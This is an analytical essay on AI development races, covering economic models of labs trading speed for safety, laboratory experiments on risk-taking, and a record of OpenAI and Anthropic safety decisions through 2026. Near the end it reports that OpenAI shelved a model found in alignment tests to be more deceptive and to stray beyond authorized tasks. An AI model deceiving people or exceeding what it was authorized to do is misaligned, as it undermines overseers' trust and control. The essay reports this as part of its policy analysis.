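The example simplifies in several ways. It doesn't reward the labs for arriving sooner, so two labs that could make a binding agreement would choose to stand still, which exaggerates the case for slowing down. The labs can improve safety only by going slower, not by spending money on it. They also choose once and never see who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players who fell behind were more inclined to take risks. The 50% limit comes from the formulas for winning and catastrophe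 and has no significance for real AI. Finally, L covers only the labs' own losses, so harm to everyone else doesn't affect either lab's choice, however large it is.

### Gan's three reasons to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs that have a reason to arrive early and tries to measure how much of their haste comes from competing with each other. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for research on stronger models. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

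Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means more months with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk.

A lab has three reasons to hurry anyway. First, money is worth more the sooner it arrives (ordinary discounting). Second, with three equal labs, each counts only a third of the danger it adds (the hazard externality). Third, an earlier lab is more likely to win the contest for the commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

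Gan compares these forces by calculating how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the takeoff period, which is about 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%. For a racing lab, the threshold is 0.083, of which discounting contributes 0.0025, the hazard externality 0.005 and the contest 0.075. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, the threshold is 0.0025, one thirty-third as high.

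| Situation | Computing used for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

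If Gan removes the contest first, that closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger reacts to every private benefit of speed, including the benefit of winning, as if it were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, which is a fairer summary than 91%.

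In Gan's model, a larger prize makes catastrophe more likely. When the prize equals the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, labs put 8% of their computing into research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. When the prize is three times that value, as in Gan's main case, the probability is 75%. At nine times, labs put everything except the safety share into research, and the probability is 81%. The first tripling of the prize adds 26 percentage points and the second adds 6, though the second would probably add more if the labs had more computing left to move into research. Multiplying both the prize and the value each lab keeps by ten changes nothing, for the same reason as in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues.

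Under the common rule, the probability stays at about 6% for all three prizes. Some lab will win the prize whatever speed the rule sets, so the labs as a group gain nothing from racing for it.

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets how quickly safety research works using a judgment from the same example, that strict safety rules would cut the 75% to about 40%. He also assumes that racing labs use half their computing for research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them choose that. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption rather than a prediction, and a large role for the contest is partly built into the model.

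The contest explains less of the gap if the assumed danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so the contest isn't needed to explain that speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5% to 10%. He argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable but leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

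The model also leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period. That is a serious omission for questions about market size, since Anthropic depends heavily on sales of its newest models. Such sales could push a lab to release models quickly even if it had no hope of winning the final prize.

### The White House Accord and other ways to slow down

On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a safety pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, have an internal team check these controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

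Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a lab gains as much from speed as before. The accord could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would also increase their research share from 50% to 75%, since extra speed would be less dangerous. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4%.

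Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If safety knowledge grew 25% faster and the labs kept to their old speed, the danger would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up, so the danger would fall only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the accord changes nothing that a lab in the model cares about. Real audits could have effects that the model leaves out. For example, a company may postpone an AI model after an auditor finds a serious problem, even though the accord sets no speed limit. Gan acknowledges that the model cannot measure how well the monitoring works.

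Restraint by a single lab does little in this model. If one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that binding all three labs would achieve. Companies have sometimes delayed models on their own. On these numbers, their rivals' reactions matter more than the delay itself, and those reactions depend on the prize. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times each lab's other value, and speed up if it is less.

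Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab published its findings on AI capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would face all the danger its research added to the shared technology. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### When the size of the prize drops out

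Market size has no effect in two models by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University. In the first, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company compares the percentage by which its profits would grow with the chance of disaster.

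Suppose another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. A company should continue whether it earns $1 billion or $100 billion a year. If the chance of disaster rises to 4%, it should stop, as long as its rival stops too. A forecast that multiplies all future profits by ten changes neither percentage, so it doesn't change the decision.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets companies slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, which is slower than a company racing at its maximum speed of 1. Danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the danger is constant once it begins, at rate λ, the outcomes are:

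- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, only the safe pace survives of these two.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, the companies could settle into either pattern. Each would be better off if both kept to the safe pace, but in Fudenberg and Koh's example with these limits, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If companies come to believe that each step in capability will raise profits faster, so that α is 3, the limits rise to 1 and 1.5, and a danger of 0.9 is too low to sustain a safe pace.

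In this race model, a market projection can therefore do harm only by changing how much more companies expect to earn from a better AI system. A projection that the AI market will be worth $30 trillion has no effect if a company with today's technology would get the same share of it as a company with next year's. A prediction that only the best system will sell has a large effect even if the market is small.

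Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to sustain. Companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and the longer they wait to release them, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival notices. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information increases danger, because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and cannot react. Here, by contrast, a company that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response helps keep both slow.

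Both models assume that a disaster costs a company only its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down more readily if they also counted harm to society. If that harm were a fixed loss, like L in the worked example, the size of the market would again affect the decision, because larger profits would offset more of the loss.

### Whether a valuable company is more careful

One objection to this argument is that large markets make companies valuable, and valuable companies have more to lose. Several models support this. In the last column of the two-lab table, the loss grows with the prize, and the probability of catastrophe stays at 25%. In Gan's model, tripling each lab's other value while keeping the prize the same would lower the probability from 75% to 49%. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between safe players and faster unsafe ones. An unsafe player can suffer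 a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, so a player that has earned more has more reason to be careful.

But a company avoids that loss only if its own restraint prevents the catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* argues that a shared catastrophe does not affect a company's decision to race unless someone makes the company bear the cost. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, the company faces the same loss whether or not it races.

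In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that since a catastrophe would affect the companies whether or not they took part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This reply is too strong if every additional lab adds its own danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, argues that a pause by both sides can be the only equilibrium when a losing lab's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose each lab that builds the system has an independent 20% chance of destroying everything. The chance of survival is 80% if one lab builds it and 64% if both do. If winning is worth 100 to a lab and a rival's win is worth 80, the average outcome of an even race is worth 90 if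 everyone survives. Joining is then worth 0.64 × 90, or about 58, and staying out is worth 0.80 × 80, or 64, so the lab should stay out. If a rival's win is worth only 20, the lab should join, because joining is worth about 38 and staying out is worth 16.

The objection is therefore strongest for companies that would still do well if a rival won. A company with a profitable business outside AI, such as Google, fits that description better than one whose survival depends on leading.

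### Whether customers punish unsafe systems

Another objection is that safety helps a product sell. Jensen and his colleagues allow for this in their model, in which labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. At θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves the odds of a safe outcome unless the lab spends more on safety. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier, which could describe a market in which only safe systems perform well. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it crashed often.

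Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reply that market competition has not kept harmful products off the market. Customers are good at punishing faults they notice, such as a coding assistant that deletes files. They are much worse at judging a small chance of a disaster that has never happened, especially if most of the victims would be other people. A lab could have an excellent reputation for reliability and still create large risks for third parties.

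Customer pressure could mislead a company about its own systems. If complaints fall because a model has stopped making everyday mistakes, managers may take that as evidence that it is safe in other ways.

### Whether more money buys more safety

A large expected market also brings in capital, which companies could spend on safety. Jensen and his colleagues fix the prize at 1, but in their equations a tenfold larger prize has the same effect on a lab's choices as cutting both the price of computing and the loss from a disaster to a tenth.

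With identical labs, cheaper computing makes the race safer if θ is below a threshold and more dangerous if θ is above it. The threshold is 1 when performance and safety improve equally fast with computing. Above the threshold, a larger prize increases the danger in two ways, because labs use the cheaper computing mainly for performance and also lose relatively less in a disaster. Below it, cheaper computing improves safety but the smaller relative loss reduces it, so the net effect is unclear. These patterns come from solving many cases numerically, not from a general proof.

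Jensen and colleagues also modeled a subsidy that gives only one lab cheap computing. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous. A subsidy large enough to leave rivals with no realistic chance makes it safe, because the leader can stop worrying about performance and spend its resources on safety. They point out that this result holds only if a lab gains nothing from higher performance beyond a better chance of winning. A company that can sell every improvement would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

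In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on a critical "market size", which seems to mean the number of firms rather than their sales. More resources make AGI safer below that size and more dangerous above it. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so they can afford both safety and progress.

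In this model, adding firms increases the danger even if total resources stay the same, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Gan finds a similar effect when each lab keeps its own computing. If the danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

An investment boom can increase both the money per company and the number of companies, and judging by these models, the extra companies could undo any benefit of the extra money. A projection that helps one leader raise enough money to end the race would have very different consequences from one that helps five companies stay in it. The 2026 boom looks more like the second case, since it has funded several rival labs at once.

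## Experiments on risk-taking in races

People in laboratory contests take more risk when more of the prize goes to the winner. An experiment modeled on an AI race suggests that people also take more risk after a rival does. It is less clear what people do when the whole prize gets larger, and race models give conflicting predictions on this question.

### An AI race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants and asked each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged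 nine rounds. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earn a little in each round. If both play Safe, they get 1 point each, and if both play Unsafe, they get 2 each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6.

Players who make Unsafe moves risk a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, but only if they win or tie. Their moves don't put other players at risk. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback.

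These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players always choose Safe, each can expect 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once in a nine-round race, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

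The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is barely significant (p = 0.049 after correcting for three comparisons). This group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and the course of the game.

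Players may have had good reason to treat maximum risks of 60% and 90% alike, because at high risk the loser can expect more points than the winner. If one player always chooses Unsafe while the other starts with Safe and then copies, the first player wins after nine rounds. At a maximum risk of 90%, however, that player can expect only about 12 points, because a setback is so likely. The second player loses by half a step and keeps about 17. This result may not apply to real AI races, because a catastrophe would probably also harm the company that came second.

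### What the players reacted to

The study's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. These analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards. In the table, a positive number means Unsafe was more likely, and bold marks results significant at the 5% level. The models with interactions let the effect of each factor depend on the others.

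| Factor | Simple model | With interactions | With interactions and first move | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent just played Unsafe | **0.86** | **0.64** | **0.61** | 0.28 |
| Each step ahead of the opponent | 0.11 | −0.24 | **−0.30** | −0.29 |
| Player just played Unsafe | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 | **−0.62** |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | – | – | 0.22 | – |

The most dependable result is that players choose Unsafe more often after their opponent has done so, an effect that is positive in every model. In the simple model, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it 70% of the time after the opponent has. The effect is much smaller in the preregistered model and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, which may absorb some of the players' reactions to each other. *Contests with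 sequential moves* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a different game, where later investors responded aggressively to earlier players' spending.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The estimated effect changes sign between models, and the only significant estimate is borderline (p = 0.048). In the models with interactions, the estimate of −0.30 applies only to rounds after both players chose Safe. For rounds after both chose Unsafe, the terms add up to about +0.20, so the player who was ahead was, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Such rounds were common, since players chose Unsafe in 58% of all decisions. Falling behind may therefore lead players who have been careful so far to choose Unsafe, but the data don't show that it makes players in general less safe.

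Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations. Each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the regressions can't isolate the effect of a single Unsafe move.

The experiment varied the risk but kept the prize at 100 points, so it can't show whether a larger prize would have led to more Unsafe play. This is its biggest gap for the question of market projections. Players also couldn't harm each other or anyone else, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality. And the players were individuals competing for £2, while an AI company has a board, staff who may object, and a reputation to protect.

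### Dividing the same prize differently

Other experiments do vary the prize, but mostly by changing how contestants share a fixed total. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) let 336 students at Wuhan University choose how risky their scores would be. Each student placed 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, and each marker gave that score a 1% chance. The average score could not exceed 9. Students could play it safe by putting every marker on 9, or gamble by putting most on 0 and the rest on 40. A computer then drew one score for each student and awarded prizes by rank.

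Every four-person contest awarded 400 points in total. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores students chose, which measures how much risk they took.

| Prizes, from last place to first | Risk taken | Risk predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

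Students took more than twice as much risk when nearly everything went to the winner as when only the last player lost out. Risk also rose with the number of rivals, from 6.2 when two students competed for the 370 points to 9.2 when four did. In the theory behind the experiment, only the division of the prizes matters, so making them all ten times as large would not change how much risk players take. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, risk-taking also stays the same when a forecast raises the value of winning and losing in proportion.

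Winner-take-all prizes may increase risk-taking without drawing much more effort. For *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) ran three-person contests with 237 people in Copenhagen for prizes totalling 360 Danish crowns, about $61. Contestants could pay to raise their expected score, which the researchers call effort, or to make their score more variable, choosing from 0 to 30 units of each. They bought an average of 5.5 units of variability when the winner took everything and 3.8 when the top two shared the money equally. Their effort was almost the same, at 17.5 and 17.1 units. Both differences were in the direction theory predicted, but much smaller than the predicted gaps of 10 versus 0 for variability and 30 versus 18 for effort.

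Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, likewise found that people took more risk when a smaller share of contestants could win. Some of this risk-taking is a mistake. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive tournament, fewer than 10% of people followed that strategy in the first rounds. People took less risk when they had fewer rivals and when they could no longer see what the previous winner had done.

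Competition for a single prize can also make people give up. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, offered 56 people a chance at a $40 prize for an "innovation" that might be impossible. Each attempt meant forgoing a sure $6. People made the most attempts when everyone who succeeded would share the prize and nobody could see a rival's results. When only the first person to succeed would win the prize, an early failure could discourage people from trying again, since a rival might already have won.

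Together, these experiments suggest that companies are more likely to take risks if a projection leads them to expect that the leader will take most of the market than if it only makes the market look bigger.

### Followers in patent races

Experiments on patent races mostly find that followers invest no more than leaders, and sometimes less. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory in which the gap between two competitors determines how much each invests. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were still within reach, and the results gave the theory only limited support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of players chose no, low or high research spending until one of them reached a target. Tied players spent the most and followers the least. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) also found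 that investment was highest when rivals were close.

The form of the prize also affects people who fall behind. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared one large prize with a series of small ones. The large prize produced more effort, though less than theory predicted, but it intimidated those who had fallen behind. With repeated small prizes, they worked harder than leaders who had started with the same effort.

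These results may differ from those of the AI race because a follower who spends money on research loses it if the attempt fails, while an Unsafe move in the AI race leaves a player who ends up losing no worse off. An AI company that falls behind faces both situations, since faster research requires more computing power but shorter safety tests save money. It could therefore cut both its research budget and its safety tests.

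### Whether a large figure anchors valuations

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a house after visiting it and reading a packet of information. Only the listed price differed between groups. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. Raising the listed price by $18,000 therefore raised the average valuation by about $7,400, or 41% of the increase.

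Even absurd numbers can shift people's estimates. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked one group whether Gandhi was older or younger than 140 when he died, and another whether he was older or younger than 9. The first group then guessed about 67 on average, and the second about 50. Similarly, an investor who dismisses a projection of a $30 trillion market might still settle on a higher valuation than one who never saw the figure.

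None of these experiments involved a market forecast or people investing their own money, and anchoring is less reliable when people set prices. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a well-known pricing experiment and found a much weaker effect than the original study did. The studies of company name changes are not evidence of anchoring, because a new name is not a number that could anchor a valuation.

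Real and imagined stakes can also affect people differently. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries. Multiplying the real payoffs by 20 or more made people more cautious, but multiplying hypothetical payoffs by the same amounts did not. If this carries over to contests, a company might be more careful when a real fortune is at stake than when the fortune is only projected. That is speculative, because the people choosing lotteries were not competing against anyone.

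### Varying the announced prize

To isolate the effect of a projection, researchers would have to change what players hear about the prize while keeping the prize the same. They could adapt the AI race to do this without lying. Every race would pay £10, but players would not know the amount. Beforehand, other participants would each look briefly at a jar containing the money and write down an estimate. The researchers would take ten of these estimates and show the highest to half the pairs of players and the lowest to the other half, describing it in both cases as one person's estimate.

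The rules would need to wipe out both players' earnings when either has a setback, so that the players share the danger. Each player would also need to start with £5 that a setback would take away, because the race models predict that a larger prize matters most when players can also lose a fixed amount.

Before the race, players would guess the prize and earn a bonus for accuracy. If both groups guessed the same amount, the estimates had not affected their beliefs. If the groups guessed differently but played alike, the higher estimate had changed players' beliefs but had not made them race harder.

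A third group of pairs could learn that their estimate was the highest of ten, which would show whether a warning removes the effect. In a fourth group, only one player would see the high estimate, and both would know this. If the other player also chose Unsafe more often, that would support the idea that companies hurry because their rivals believe the hype.

The experiment would have to be large. The 10% and 60% risk groups in the AI race differed by about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, researchers need about 135 independent observations per group. Because partners influence each other, the cautious choice is to count each pair as one observation, which means about 270 people per group and more than 1,000 across all four groups. The original experiment had 49 to 70 pairs per group.

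## How AI companies have chosen between speed and safety

The best-documented cases of an AI company giving up safety work for speed come from OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model over safety concerns, and Anthropic also delayed training its next one. Company leaders and staff often mention rivals when they explain such decisions, but they almost never mention market forecasts. Leaks and published policies reveal much more about these two companies than about Google, Meta or xAI, so these cases may not be typical of the industry.

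### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. ChatGPT was about seven months old and chips were scarce, so any chips the team used could not serve customers or train the next model.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that it never received close to the promised 20%. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, August 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company did have a lot more to do.

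How badly OpenAI broke the promise depends on what the promise meant. One person told Fortune that the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 200 a year later. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team was due 5 units a year, which by then would be only 2.5% of the total. The *New Yorker* later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In this example, that is roughly 40% to 80% of what even the weaker promise required.

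The evidence that products competed with safety research for chips is fairly strong, since six people gave similar accounts and Leike blamed products on the record. But these were products OpenAI was already selling or about to launch. Internal politics may also have played a part. Sutskever helped to remove Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, which probably hurt the team's later requests.

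### From six months of tests to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. In May 2024 it compressed testing of its next major model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date, the *Washington Post* reported. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

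By April 2025, some testers had less than a week to safety-test OpenAI's models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. The eight people the newspaper spoke to described less thorough tests, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the dangers that testers found, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework.

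OpenAI's main defence is that better methods take less time. The revised framework relies partly on "scalable" evaluations, automated tests that the company can run more often. GPT-4 is also a harsh comparison, because it was a much bigger advance than many later releases. If a company tests one model for 26 weeks and then tests each of ten updates for one week, testing time per release falls by 96%, but the total for the ten updates is only about 62% less than for the first model.

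That defence doesn't cover dangers that take a long time to find. Automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

News accounts attributed the shorter tests to competition. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) mentioned a former researcher's warning about arms-race dynamics. GPT-4o's launch date fits this explanation well. Several insiders said the tests had become shorter, but the claim that competition was the reason relies more on journalists' interpretation of the timing.

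### Permission to relax safeguards

Four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI published the revision of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what it must do before releasing a dangerous model. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

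The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the rival has been most careless. If anyone can already use one company's model to plan an attack, a second model with the same weakness adds little danger, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards a great deal. Several companies with such a clause could lower their standards one after another, each staying slightly more careful than the worst. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards, and the duty to announce a change is a real check if the company follows it.

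Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change had no stated connection to rivals.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a promise to pause training with more flexible responses, Semafor reported. In the original policy, published in September 2023, the company had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model was safe. A board member described that promise as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A version from October 2024 had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without similar protection.

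Anthropic's stated reasons were about its rivals. According to *PC Gamer*, the company argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) both include an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

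This is the argument from the race models that a company gains nothing by staying out of a race that will be equally dangerous without it. The argument holds only if rivals would not slow down if Anthropic stayed out, and if Anthropic's own models add little danger. Neither is certain, and Anthropic was one of the two or three companies setting the pace.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review. Anthropic (2026) says the new version keeps what had worked and makes the company's decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the reports but noted that they still depend largely on the company's own account of itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Mowshowitz,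 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". Both he and the GovAI researchers still preferred that Anthropic retreat from its commitments openly rather than quietly break them later.

These clauses are the clearest evidence in this record that rivals affect safety policy, because the companies themselves wrote down the connection. The clauses don't show how much safety work either company has dropped because of its rivals.

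### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Several safety staff left Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

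On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

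The public facts don't show who is right. A company has to protect sensitive information, and in 2026 some of what safety researchers knew could have helped hackers. But outside evaluators can only check what people inside are willing to discuss. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, OpenAI lost more safety work than just that of the three people it fired.

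These departures are weak evidence about the role of money, because the people who leave in protest are the ones most worried about safety, while colleagues who think the company is careful enough stay and say little. Robinson and Coxon also made general criticisms, which are harder to check than a complaint about a particular test or deadline.

### Two models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to break into computer systems, giving it only to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable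 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic therefore gave up perhaps two months of general sales of its best model. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, because Anthropic was short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. But the company also spent those months helping others repair their software, which a shortage of computing power does not easily explain.

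OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, in November. That month, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

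OpenAI shelved a scheduled product while rivals were releasing theirs, which is better evidence of restraint than any written policy. The delay may have contributed to the company's revenue stalling in October and November.

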